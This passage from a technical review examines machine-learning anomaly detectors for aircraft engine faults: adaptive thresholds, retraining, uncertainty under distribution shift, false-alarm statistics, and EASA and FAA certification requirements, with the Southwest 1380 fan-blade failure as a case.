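Sometimes a detector separates healthy from faulty readings well in every condition, but its scores are higher in some conditions than in others. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (Jensen, Hammershøi and colleagues, 2026) reports this for a small electric motor. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.86 and 1 at each of 14 speeds, but 0.68 when the speeds were pooled, because healthy readings at one speed could score higher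 than faulty readings at another.

One detector predicts the signals of one type of sensor, such as vibration, from those of other types, such as motor current. In an experiment on a motor with a broken rotor bar, it was trained at no load and 25% load, then tested at all five loads up to 100%. Its area under the curve was 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the best autoencoder that used a single type of sensor. At full load it was only 0.61, so predicting across sensors only partly solved the problem of telling a fault from an unfamiliar load.

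To deal with the shifting scores, the software keeps a running mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the scores in each operating condition $c$. A score $s$ raises the alarm if

$$s > \mu_c + \kappa_{\text{alarm}}\,\sigma_c$$

The software updates its statistics only if the score is below a second limit, the gate, which is no higher than the first:

$$s \le \mu_c + \kappa_{\text{gate}}\,\sigma_c \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mu_c \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\mu_c + \beta s$$

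The rate $\beta$ sets how quickly the mean adjusts to new scores, and the gate is meant to keep faulty readings out of the statistics. On the small motor, this threshold caught 95% of the faulty samples, but the reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 16% of the healthy ones.

When a machine enters a condition it has never run in, the threshold starts from healthy scores in other conditions and then adapts. This works only if the first readings in the new condition are healthy. Jensen and colleagues therefore assume that a machine classified as healthy just before a change of condition is still healthy just after it. This is reasonable for a change that takes a second on a test bench, but less so for an aircraft, which may first enter a new condition while taking off from a hot airport with its engine under heavy load. The classification before the change also comes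 from the detector, so a fault it has already missed can become part of the new baseline.

The experiments don't test this assumption. In the more realistic of two test sequences, every new load began with healthy data, so the assumption was true by design. Jensen and colleagues also chose the threshold's settings by F1 score, which can't be calculated without faulty examples. They treat operating conditions as a list of separate, known states and leave continuously varying conditions, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, to future work.

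### Retraining a fleet model

Ameri and colleagues provide the evidence closest to airline use, with cruise snapshots from 138 Rolls-Royce engines over more than three years. One neural network, trained on the whole fleet, predicts each engine's readings from altitude, Mach number, air temperature and the speed of the low-pressure shaft. An autoencoder then turns the residuals into a code $z$. Its training includes a penalty for placing two flights of the same engine far apart, with a weight of

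$$\lambda = e^{-\gamma \Delta t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between the flights and $\gamma$ reflects how fast the engine should age. Flights close together in time should therefore have similar codes, while those a year apart may differ. The weight is zero for flights on either side of a maintenance visit. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the latest code and the average code of the engine's last $k$ flights.

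The detector caught 81.8% of the faults when its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 2%. Faults were so rare that only 1.5% of the flagged snapshots were faulty. The faults affected fuel use and maintenance costs rather than safety.

The network's errors in predicting turbine temperature grew steadily as the fleet changed. Software detects this by comparing recent errors, or residuals, with those from a reference period. It triggers retraining only when a shift is large enough to matter in practice, for example 0.2 standard deviations, and either lasts for several weeks or appears in several variables at once. Monitoring residuals instead of raw readings prevents seasonal changes from triggering retraining. A new model replaces the old one only if it performs better in validation.

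Ameri and colleagues compared retraining on all past data with retraining on a recent window. Both reduced the error considerably. The recent window gave the smaller error for turbine temperature and took about 35% less computing time, while the full history made the autoencoder more consistent across the fleet. They warn that a recent window can leave out rare fault patterns that still matter.

The study lacked reliable fault labels across the three years, so it could not measure whether retraining preserved fault detection. Smaller prediction errors are weak evidence that it did, because a model that had learned to predict faulty readings would also have small errors.

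### How a detector can learn a fault as normal

The main objection to adaptation is that a slowly growing fault looks like the slow, healthy change that the detector is supposed to follow. A simple calculation shows how slow a fault must be to escape. Suppose a detector scores each flight by its average residual and updates its baseline as Jensen and colleagues do, with $\beta = 0.05$. The alarm is 3 K above the baseline and the gate is 2 K above it. If a fault raises the residual by $d$ on every flight and noise is ignored, the gap between the residual and the baseline approaches

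$$\text{gap} = \frac{d}{\beta}$$

As long as this is below the gate, the baseline keeps following the fault. Here, that requires $d$ to be below 0.1 K per flight, which for the compressor is an efficiency loss of less than 0.02% per flight.

| Growth of the fault | Alarm with a fixed baseline | Alarm with the adaptive baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 K per flight | flight 7 | flight 7 |
| 0.05 K per flight | flight 61 | never |

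Adaptation does not hinder detection of the fast fault, because the gate closes on the fifth flight and the baseline stops moving. With the slow fault, the compressor has lost 1% of its efficiency after 100 flights, yet the residual is only 1 K above the baseline. A fault that speeds up, as those in N-CMAPSS do, would eventually develop faster than the baseline adapts, but the alarm would come later than without adaptation.

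Comparing an engine with its own recent flights has the same weakness. If a reading drifts steadily by $d$ per flight, the average of the last $k$ flights trails it by $d(k+1)/2$. For the slow fault above, a 20-flight average trails by about 0.5 K. Ameri and colleagues deliberately accept this because they assume that faults develop quickly and engines age slowly. Their fleet-wide network is better protected, because each engine supplies less than 1% of its training data. A 5 K fault in one engine would shift the fleet average by only about 0.04 K if the effect were proportional. The network would not have this protection against a problem that developed in most of the engines at once.

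Each proposed safeguard depends on an assumption of this kind:

| Safeguard | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Update only on low scores | a fault soon pushes the score past the gate | the fault grows slowly |
| Adapt to operating conditions only | a fault doesn't change them | the inputs include a quantity that the fault affects |
| Compare the engine with its recent past | faults are faster than ageing | a slow fault enters the comparison |
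| Reset the history after maintenance | the engine comes back healthy | a badly fitted part becomes the new normal |
| Trust the first readings in a new condition | a healthy engine stays healthy through the change | the change itself causes damage, or the detector had already missed a fault |

A gate can also fail by being too strict. In the power-plant study, the retrained detector checked each new fortnight of readings and added them to its training data only if it had flagged few enough of them. It ended with no false alarms on seven turbines, but on four others it flagged between 73% and 90% of the healthy readings, probably because it had rejected the first unfamiliar fortnight and so never learned the new conditions. The method was clearly better than no retraining only when the gate accepted fortnights with more than 15% of their readings flagged. At that setting, the detector would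 also train on faulty readings if a fault affected one reading in ten.

A detector could keep an unadapted copy of its baseline and raise an alarm if the adaptive baseline moves too far from it. In the compressor example, a limit of 3 K would catch the slow fault on about flight 79. A fixed baseline would catch it earlier, on flight 61, because the adaptive baseline trails the residual by about 1 K. The limit would also flag any healthy engine that had aged by the same amount, so engineers would have to decide how much total wear justifies an inspection. None of these studies tests such a limit.

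### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A detector can classify a flight as "healthy", "faulty", or flown in conditions its training data didn't cover. In the third case, it can leave the flight's score out of the decision about whether the engine has a fault.

The simplest way is to check whether $w$ resembles the training data before looking at the residual. In the example, inlet air at 318 K is well beyond the training maximum of 305 K. Checking each variable separately isn't enough, because an altitude and a Mach number can both be ordinary while their combination is new. The Mahalanobis distance, applied to $w$ instead of to the residuals, detects many of these new combinations. This kind of check identifies only the first of the three changes, because a new thermometer or an older engine leaves $w$ as it was.

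Alternatively, the model can estimate its own uncertainty. Hartwell, Montana and colleagues (2021), in *In-flight Novelty Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed a network for use on board the aircraft that predicts both a reading's mean $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$. Training minimises the average of

$$\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted uncertainty, and the second penalises predicting a large uncertainty everywhere. The anomaly score is the squared error divided by $\sigma^2$, so a 10 K error scores 16 if the network predicts a standard deviation of 2.5 K, but only 1 if it predicts 10 K.

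On C-MAPSS data with six operating conditions, the average score was 0.98 in the first half of the engines' recorded lives and 3.47 in the second half, when the damage was greater. On one engine examined in detail, the score repeatedly dropped in conditions unlike the training data, even where the prediction error was fairly large. This prevents false alarms, but it would lower a faulty engine's score in those conditions just as much. A low score can therefore mean either that the engine looks healthy or that the conditions are too unfamiliar to tell, and a detector should report these cases separately.

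Hartwell and colleagues also tested the system on real data from 116 flights of one engine. The engine had a confirmed fault that began with a spike in compressor outlet pressure. During the spike, the networks that predicted this pressure and the turbine temperature became much less certain, because the fault had pushed other engine readings they used as inputs outside the training range. This made the fault look like an unfamiliar condition. The system still detected it, mainly through the network that predicted fan-shaft speed. It also found similar patterns one, three and six flights earlier, which the existing monitoring had missed. Hartwell and colleagues could not tell whether an odd shaft-speed signal on another flight was a fault or harmless.

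If the uncertainty depends on $w$ alone, a fault can't increase it in this way. But the detector then can't use the relations between sensors that help it detect small faults, so separate models for the two jobs may be better.

### Uncertainty estimates under increasing shift

An uncertainty estimate is useful here only if it grows when the data are unlike those the model was trained on. In *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors*, Biggio, Wieland and colleagues (2021) used nine simulated engines to train and test models, based on Gaussian processes, that predict how many flights an engine has left. One test engine flew shorter and lower routes than the training engines, and late in its life the uncertainty was larger than for the other two test engines. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single engine, and the task was predicting remaining life, not detecting faults.

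Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran a much broader test in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, applying 12 methods to seven engineering datasets, including concrete strength, power-plant output and C-MAPSS. Each method had to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The test had three levels: data like the training data, a soft shift towards less common conditions, and a hard shift to conditions that were rare or absent in training.

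On familiar data, conformal methods, which calibrate their intervals on separate data, covered at least 94.6% of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval averaged between 40% and 75% coverage over the seven datasets. If an operating-condition model's intervals had coverage this low, and every reading outside its interval raised an alarm, the false-alarm rate would rise from the intended 5% to between 25% and 60%.

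The methods failed in different ways. Models built from decision trees gave intervals of constant width beyond the training range. Groups of neural networks correctly ranked which predictions were worst, but made all the intervals too narrow. Gaussian processes sometimes covered every true value, but with intervals twice as wide as the full range of the predicted quantity. Tuning on familiar data improved results on familiar data and under soft shift, but the size of the gain was almost unrelated to performance under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04). An airline therefore couldn't use data from its existing flights to choose the method that would work best in new conditions.

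The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. If too few do, it returns an infinitely wide interval, which amounts to no answer. It did this 98% of the time on the five datasets where the hard shift went beyond the training range. The result correctly flags these inputs as unfamiliar, but a detector that gave it on 98% of flights from a new airport would leave the engine practically unmonitored there.

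C-MAPSS has a different kind of hard shift, in which models trained to predict remaining life on engines with compressor damage were tested on a group that also included fan damage. Both groups ran under the same operating condition, and their sensor readings overlapped widely. Lawal and colleagues explain that reweighting can't detect this shift, because the inputs resemble the training data but their relation to remaining life has changed. The method then tends to give finite intervals with no guarantee. In the soft version, the training data also included a random 20% of the engines from the second group, so the models had at least a few examples of the new fault.

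A novelty check can miss a new kind of fault. This is dangerous when predicting remaining life, because the model can be confidently wrong about the engine. In anomaly detection, it is useful if the check uses only the operating conditions. A fan fault at a familiar altitude, speed, throttle setting and inlet temperature then passes the check, as it should, and the detector can use the residual to find the fault. The check doesn't help when a new sensor or ageing causes the residual. In those cases, the detector still depends on maintenance records and on assumptions about how fast a healthy engine changes.

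## What use in flight safety would require

How reliable an anomaly detector must be depends on how people use its output. An airline could use the same score to advise its maintenance staff, to skip a required inspection, or to warn the crew in flight. Missed faults and false alarms have different consequences in each case, so evidence that is good enough for one use can be much too weak for another.

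### Three uses and the cost of errors

| Use | Cost of a missed fault | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to maintenance staff | small if other inspections continue, because they may still find the fault | an engineer's time, perhaps an unscheduled inspection or a delayed flight |
| Replacing a required inspection | the fault stays in the engine until something else reveals it | an inspection that the airline would have done anyway |
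| Informing the crew or the engine control | the crew gets no more warning than it would today | a diversion, a rejected take-off or the shutdown of a healthy engine |

Most of the detectors described so far are meant to advise, with scheduled inspections and fixed limits still in place. If a detector misses a fault, the airline is no worse off than it would be without the detector, as long as nobody has relaxed the other checks.

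A detector that replaces an inspection has to be at least as good at finding the specific damage that the inspection looks for. If an airline cancels the inspection because the detector's score is low, a missed fault can grow until it crosses a limit or breaks something. False alarms matter less, as long as they are less frequent than the inspections were.

Hsu and colleagues filter out false alarms by waiting three flights, but a crew that receives a warning in flight cannot wait that long and has little time to check it. Shutting down a healthy engine makes the flight more dangerous. Certification practice for large aircraft limits failures with major effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, to about one in 100,000 flight hours. A detector that raises a false alarm on 0.1% of two-hour flights does so once every 2,000 flight hours on average, which is 50 times that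 limit.

False alarms on an aircraft's two engines would not be independent either. Both engines fly through the same conditions, so a detector that misjudges one healthy engine on take-off from an unusually hot airport will probably misjudge the other. An engine control that automatically reduced thrust after an alarm could do so on both engines at once.

### The Southwest 1380 fan-blade failure

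A detector cannot help with damage that leaves its inputs unchanged. On 17 April 2018, a fan blade broke off in the left engine of Southwest Airlines flight 1380, a Boeing 737, as it climbed through about 32,000 feet. Parts of the engine's cowling hit the fuselage, a cabin window failed, and a passenger died. The engine was a CFM56-7B, the type for which Rabenoro and colleagues report a very low shutdown rate.

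In its 2019 report on the accident, the US National Transportation Safety Board traced the failure to a fatigue crack in the blade's dovetail, the part that holds the blade in the fan disc. The engine readings on the flight recorder changed abruptly when the blade broke.

A detector that uses temperatures, pressures, speeds and fuel flow would have had almost nothing to detect before that moment. The dovetail sits in a slot in the disc, outside the airflow, so a crack there has practically no effect on the fan's efficiency or flow capacity. A better neural network or a lower threshold can't detect a crack that leaves no trace in the readings.

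Vibration is a more plausible clue, because a cracked blade may bend slightly more than its neighbours, but the difference may not stand out from ordinary vibration early enough. Sensors in the fan casing can measure the bending directly by timing each blade tip as it passes, but none of the simulated datasets described above includes such measurements.

The existing inspections had missed the crack too. The board concluded that the crack was probably not detectable with the fluorescent dye used at the blades' last overhaul or in later visual checks. It expected eddy-current and ultrasonic inspections, which can find smaller cracks, to catch cracked blades in time. An airline that dropped those inspections because its engines' temperatures and pressures looked normal would lose the only checks suited to this fault.

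One accident doesn't show how many dangerous faults are invisible to a detector. Some can be detected early, such as heat damage to turbine blades, which can change gas temperatures well before anything breaks. Good results on worn compressors are not enough to claim a safety benefit. Engineers would first have to go through the failures that can endanger an aircraft and establish which ones change a measured reading, and how early.

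### How many alarms would be real

Even when a fault is visible, most alarms can be false because faults are rare. Let $p$ be the share of flights with a fault, $d$ the chance of detecting it, and $f$ the false-alarm rate per healthy flight. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one flight in 10,000 has a fault, and the detector catches 90% of faults but raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy flights. In 10,000 flights, it would raise an average of 0.9 real alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. In a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a year, it would raise about 109 alarms, nine of them real, and miss one fault.

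Better detection barely changes this. A detector that caught every fault would still have a precision of only 9%. The false-alarm rate makes far more difference:

| False alarms per healthy flight | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90% |

A precision of 8% can be acceptable if the system only gives advice. An alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12, which may well justify inspecting the inside of the engine. If that inspection finds 90% of faults and wrongly reports one in 1% of healthy engines, a positive result raises the probability to 89%. This calculation assumes that the alarm and the inspection make independent errors, which is much more likely for an inspection of the metal than for a second neural network given the same readings.

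At the same precision, 11 of every 12 warnings in the cockpit would be false. The crew could not do the follow-up inspection and could only compare the warning with the other instruments.

Showing that a false-alarm rate is low also takes a lot of healthy data. If a detector raises no false alarm in $n$ independent healthy flights, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 flights without a false alarm, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Consecutive flights of one engine on one route are not independent, so in practice more flights are needed.

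### What 17 detected faults can prove

The perfect score of KIL-AdaVAE on the 17 simulated AGTF30 faults looks like strong evidence about missed faults. To see how strong, suppose that the detector's true detection rate is $d$ and that the 17 faults are independent random examples of the faults that occur in service. The chance of detecting all of them is $d^{17}$. The lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

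$$d^{17} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.84$$

A detector that misses about one fault in six still has a 5% chance of detecting all 17 faults. If the tested detector had missed one of the 17, the limit would have fallen to 75%.

| Independent faults, all detected | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 17 | 84% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
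| 299 | 99% |

Even the 84% limit is too high, because the 17 faults are not independent. They involve only nine health parameters in five components, and a detector that finds a 2% loss in turbine efficiency will probably find a 1.5% loss as well. Counting each health parameter as one trial gives nine successes and a limit of 72%. The model's autoencoder had also trained on unlabelled records of eight of the faults. Excluding those eight leaves the nine faults in the test set, which again gives a limit of 72%.

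KIL-AdaVAE flagged all of the about 3,400 faulty readings in the test. That would support a detection rate of 99.9% only if the readings were independent, and they are not, because readings from one fault share the same damaged part, fault magnitude, engine and stretch of flight. Two hundred readings of one fault show how reliably the detector flags that fault as the noise and flight conditions vary slightly, but they give no information about a fault in a different part.

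Statisticians express this overlap as an effective sample size. If each fault supplies $m$ readings and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two readings of the same fault, then $n$ readings are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 200 readings per fault and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,400 readings are worth 34. With a correlation of 1, they are worth 17. A perfect score doesn't reveal the correlation, because outcomes that never vary can't show whether they vary together. The cautious choice is to count faults.

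These limits apply only if the tested faults represent those in service. All 17 tested faults are sudden losses in a single health parameter of a simulated engine. If half of the dangerous faults in a real fleet resembled them, the test would support an overall detection rate of only 42%, because it provides no evidence about the other half.

### What EASA asks for

In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the evidence it expects for machine learning. The paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants. In maintenance, it covers systems that support tasks meant to detect or prevent unsafe conditions, including mandatory inspections. A detector that replaced a mandatory inspection would clearly be covered, but one that only helps an airline save fuel might not be.

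An applicant first has to define the conditions in which the system will work. EASA calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain, and the more detailed conditions for the machine-learning part its operational design domain. For an engine fault detector, the operational design domain would include ranges for altitude, Mach number, throttle and inlet temperature. The range of one variable can depend on the value of another, which excludes combinations that no aircraft flies, such as very low speed at very high altitude.

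The training and test data then have to cover this domain and follow the right distribution. EASA suggests one method of checking this, which is to divide the domain into boxes and count the data points in each. Dividing each of the four operating conditions into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes. The AGTF30 study has 10,000 healthy readings, an average of one per box, but they all come from cruise and would fall into a few of the boxes. Adding engine age or the season would multiply the number of boxes.

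EASA also wants separate training, validation and test data, with the test data ideally collected from real operation and synthetic data added where appropriate. For safety-related uses, no data point may be in both the training and the test sets. A random split like the one in the helicopter study could meet that condition even though it puts nearly identical data points in both sets, so an applicant would do better to keep all the data from any one engine in the same set.

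Next, the applicant has to provide a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. EASA defines the generalisation gap $G$ as the difference between the two errors, and asks for a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ such that

$$P(G < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

One classical bound depends on the number $N$ of training examples and on the model's VC dimension $v$, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model can fit:

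$$G < \sqrt{\frac{v \log(2N/v) + \log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The operating-condition model of Hsu and colleagues has about 19,000 weights. If a detector of similar size had a VC dimension of 19,000, the bound on the gap would still be 30 percentage points with a million independent training readings and $\delta = 0.05$. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for neural networks, and points instead to bounds calculated from a large test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. The limits for 3,000 healthy flights and 17 faults are simple examples of test-set bounds.

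Finally, EASA expects monitoring in use. The system should check that the range and distribution of its inputs remain inside the design domain, and that its outputs and their confidence levels stay within specified limits. It should also record enough data for engineers to find gradual drift and reconstruct what the system did before an accident.

EASA specifies these objectives but not the tools for meeting them, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes as an open question. *MLEAP*, a 2024 research project for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, tested many ways of checking whether data are complete and representative. No single method was enough, and all needed careful expert interpretation. The project tried the methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, visual inspection for aircraft damage and collision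 avoidance for drones, but not on engine-sensor data.

### Where a healthy-only detector fits badly

EASA's approach suits a model that operates within the domain covered by its training data, but a detector trained only on healthy engines has to respond correctly to readings from faulty ones, which its training data excludes by design.

An input monitor can suppress the alarms that a fault detector is meant to raise. Suppose an applicant defines an autoencoder's design domain by the healthy ranges of all 18 of its input signals. If a damaged compressor pushes the outlet temperature out of the domain, the monitor reports that the detector's performance is no longer guaranteed. Software that discards results from outside the domain would then discard the alarm for the fault. Ordinary data preparation can also hide a fault. EASA lists capping outliers as one option for cleaning data, but capping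 a temperature at its highest healthy value would remove the excess that the detector should find.

A better arrangement is to define the domain by the operating conditions alone, as in the novelty check described earlier, so that most faults don't trigger the monitor. An argument that the detector is safe would need three parts:

- Inside the domain, healthy engines cause false alarms at no more than a stated rate. Healthy test flights can support this directly.
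- Inside the domain, the detector finds a stated share of listed faults above a stated size. Healthy data can't support this, so the evidence has to come from simulations, tests on deliberately damaged engines or faults found in service.
- Outside the domain, the system reports that it can't judge the engine, and the airline falls back on an inspection.

The fallback matters most when the detector has replaced an inspection. If the software skips flights in unfamiliar conditions, an aircraft that moves to a new route could fly for months with no inspection and no working detector. An airline would need a limit on how many flights the software can skip before someone inspects the engine.

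Generalisation bounds have the same gap, because they assume that training data and service data come from the same distribution. That assumption is reasonable for healthy flights in a well-covered domain, so a bound calculated from healthy data can limit the false-alarm rate, but not the missed-fault rate. EASA does ask for robustness tests with inputs from outside the training distribution, and an applicant could include simulated faults in them. Such tests check how most machine-learning systems handle unusual situations, but for a fault detector they would be the main test of whether it works.

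The assurance level EASA will accept also depends on whether it classifies the training as supervised or unsupervised. Levels for airborne systems range from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. EASA will at first accept nothing above level C for supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers. For unsupervised learning, in which the data don't include them, it will accept only level D, partly because generalisation bounds are harder to establish.

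An autoencoder trained on unlabelled readings counts as unsupervised under EASA's definition. An operating-condition model is arguably supervised, because the measured readings serve as the correct answers for its predictions. That would make the predictions easier to certify, but it wouldn't show that a large residual means a fault. EASA also suggests labelling the data and training a supervised model to mirror the unsupervised one, but to detect faults, the supervised model would need labelled faults, which airlines don't have.

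The guidance covers only models that stay frozen after approval, so both TARD and the power-plant detector that retrained every two weeks would fall outside it. A model that engineers retrain on the ground and freeze again could fit, but they would have to show each time that the new version still finds faults. Ameri and colleagues could not show this for their fleet.

### Rules and standards in 2026

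EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still at the proposal stage. The agency published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. The consultation page describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation.

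EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. These additions make little difference to engine trend monitoring, where a person still decides what to do.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a more detailed process for developing and certifying machine-learning systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only frozen models developed through supervised learning. It would then not cover an autoencoder trained on healthy data.

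The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works from individual applications instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe one such case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network has assurance level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and process. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

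That network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which engineers can use to calculate the right answer for any test input. They have no such reference for a fault detector on real engines. The case is a useful precedent for low-risk advice, but it doesn't establish how to show that a detector finds faults nobody has seen.

Replacing an inspection with a monitoring function also requires what regulators call maintenance credit. FAA guidance on helicopter health monitoring, in section MG 15 of Advisory Circular 29-2C, uses "credit" to mean approval of a monitoring function that adds to, replaces or intervenes in accepted maintenance practice. The applicant has to validate the particular credit as well as the equipment. Tests with deliberately damaged parts count as direct evidence. Although the guidance is for helicopters and wasn't written for machine learning, its principle carries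 over well. Approval to skip an inspection needs evidence about the damage that inspection would have found.

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) makes a similar distinction for software tools used on the ground. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

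Whether a fault detector qualifies for lighter requirements depends on what counts as its output. A mechanic who inspects the engine after every alarm verifies the alarms, but nobody checks the engines that the detector passes as healthy unless regular inspections continue. An airline that uses the detector for advice therefore has a good case for lighter requirements as long as it doesn't start skipping those inspections.

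### False alerts and trust

False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that maintenance companies are adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. EASA warns in its September 2026 paper that people may trust AI systems too much or too little.

On the Rolls-Royce fleet in the study by Ameri and colleagues, the detector raised about 65 false flags for every real one at a false-alarm rate of 2%. Its reported rates imply that roughly one snapshot in 2,700 was faulty. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03%, and raising the detection threshold enough to achieve that would miss more faults.

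Staff who have followed up dozens of false alarms may reasonably start to ignore new ones. If a detector finds 90% of faults but staff act on a random half of its alarms, they will act on only 45% of the faults. A detector that finds 60% of faults and whose alarms staff always follow up would be more useful. Tests on recorded data can't show this effect, because they count a fault as found as soon as the detector's score crosses the threshold.

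Software could make alarms easier to trust by combining repeated flags on one engine into a single case, as RAVEN does with neighbouring readings, and by showing which readings changed and in what conditions. Engineers can then rule out a replaced thermometer or an unusual route before sending anyone to the aircraft. Recording the result of each follow-up would also let the airline measure the alarms' precision in service, which matters more to its staff than the accuracy in a published test.

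### An added layer beside inspections

These detectors are easiest to justify now as an addition to existing inspections and limits. If those stay unchanged, a detector doesn't have to match them. It only has to catch some faults they would miss or find later, with few enough false alarms for staff to handle.

Suppose inspections find 90% of a certain kind of fault, a detector finds 60%, and their errors are independent. Inspections alone would miss 10% of these faults. Inspections and the detector together would miss 4% (10% × 40%), so a mediocre detector would more than halve the number of missed faults.

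The reply is that people may not keep the other layer as it was. An inspector who knows that the detector has found nothing may look less carefully, and a manager under pressure to cut costs may lengthen the interval between inspections. The figures then change:

| Situation | Missed, if the detector can see the fault | Missed, if the fault doesn't affect the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone, finding 90% | 10% | 10% |
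| Detector added, inspections unchanged | 4% | 10% |
| Detector added, inspections find 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Detector added, inspections find 70% | 12% | 30% |

If inspectors become less careful and find only 75% of faults, the detector's benefit is gone. The detector does not help find hidden cracks like the one on flight 1380, so for those faults any less careful inspection makes the airline less safe. How much less careful inspectors would become depends on people and organisations, and none of the detection experiments measures it.

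An airline can reduce this risk by keeping inspection intervals fixed, withholding low anomaly scores from inspectors until they have recorded their findings, and listing the kinds of damage that the detector can't pick up. It can also run a new detector for a trial period without issuing alerts and compare its scores with what mechanics find.

A silent trial would be slow to produce strong evidence about missed faults. With one new fault per 10,000 flights, a fleet that makes 100,000 flights a year would need almost six years to collect 59 independent faults, which is enough to support a 95% detection rate if the detector missed none of them. A single miss would raise the requirement to 93 faults and more than nine years. An engine maker that pooled data from many airlines could collect enough faults much sooner, but its count would still exclude faults that both the detector and the inspections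 missed.

Continued inspections also make such a count possible. When mechanics find damage in an engine that the detector had classified as healthy, the airline learns about a missed fault before it causes a failure. If the airline dropped the inspections, it would lose most of its evidence about how often the detector misses faults.
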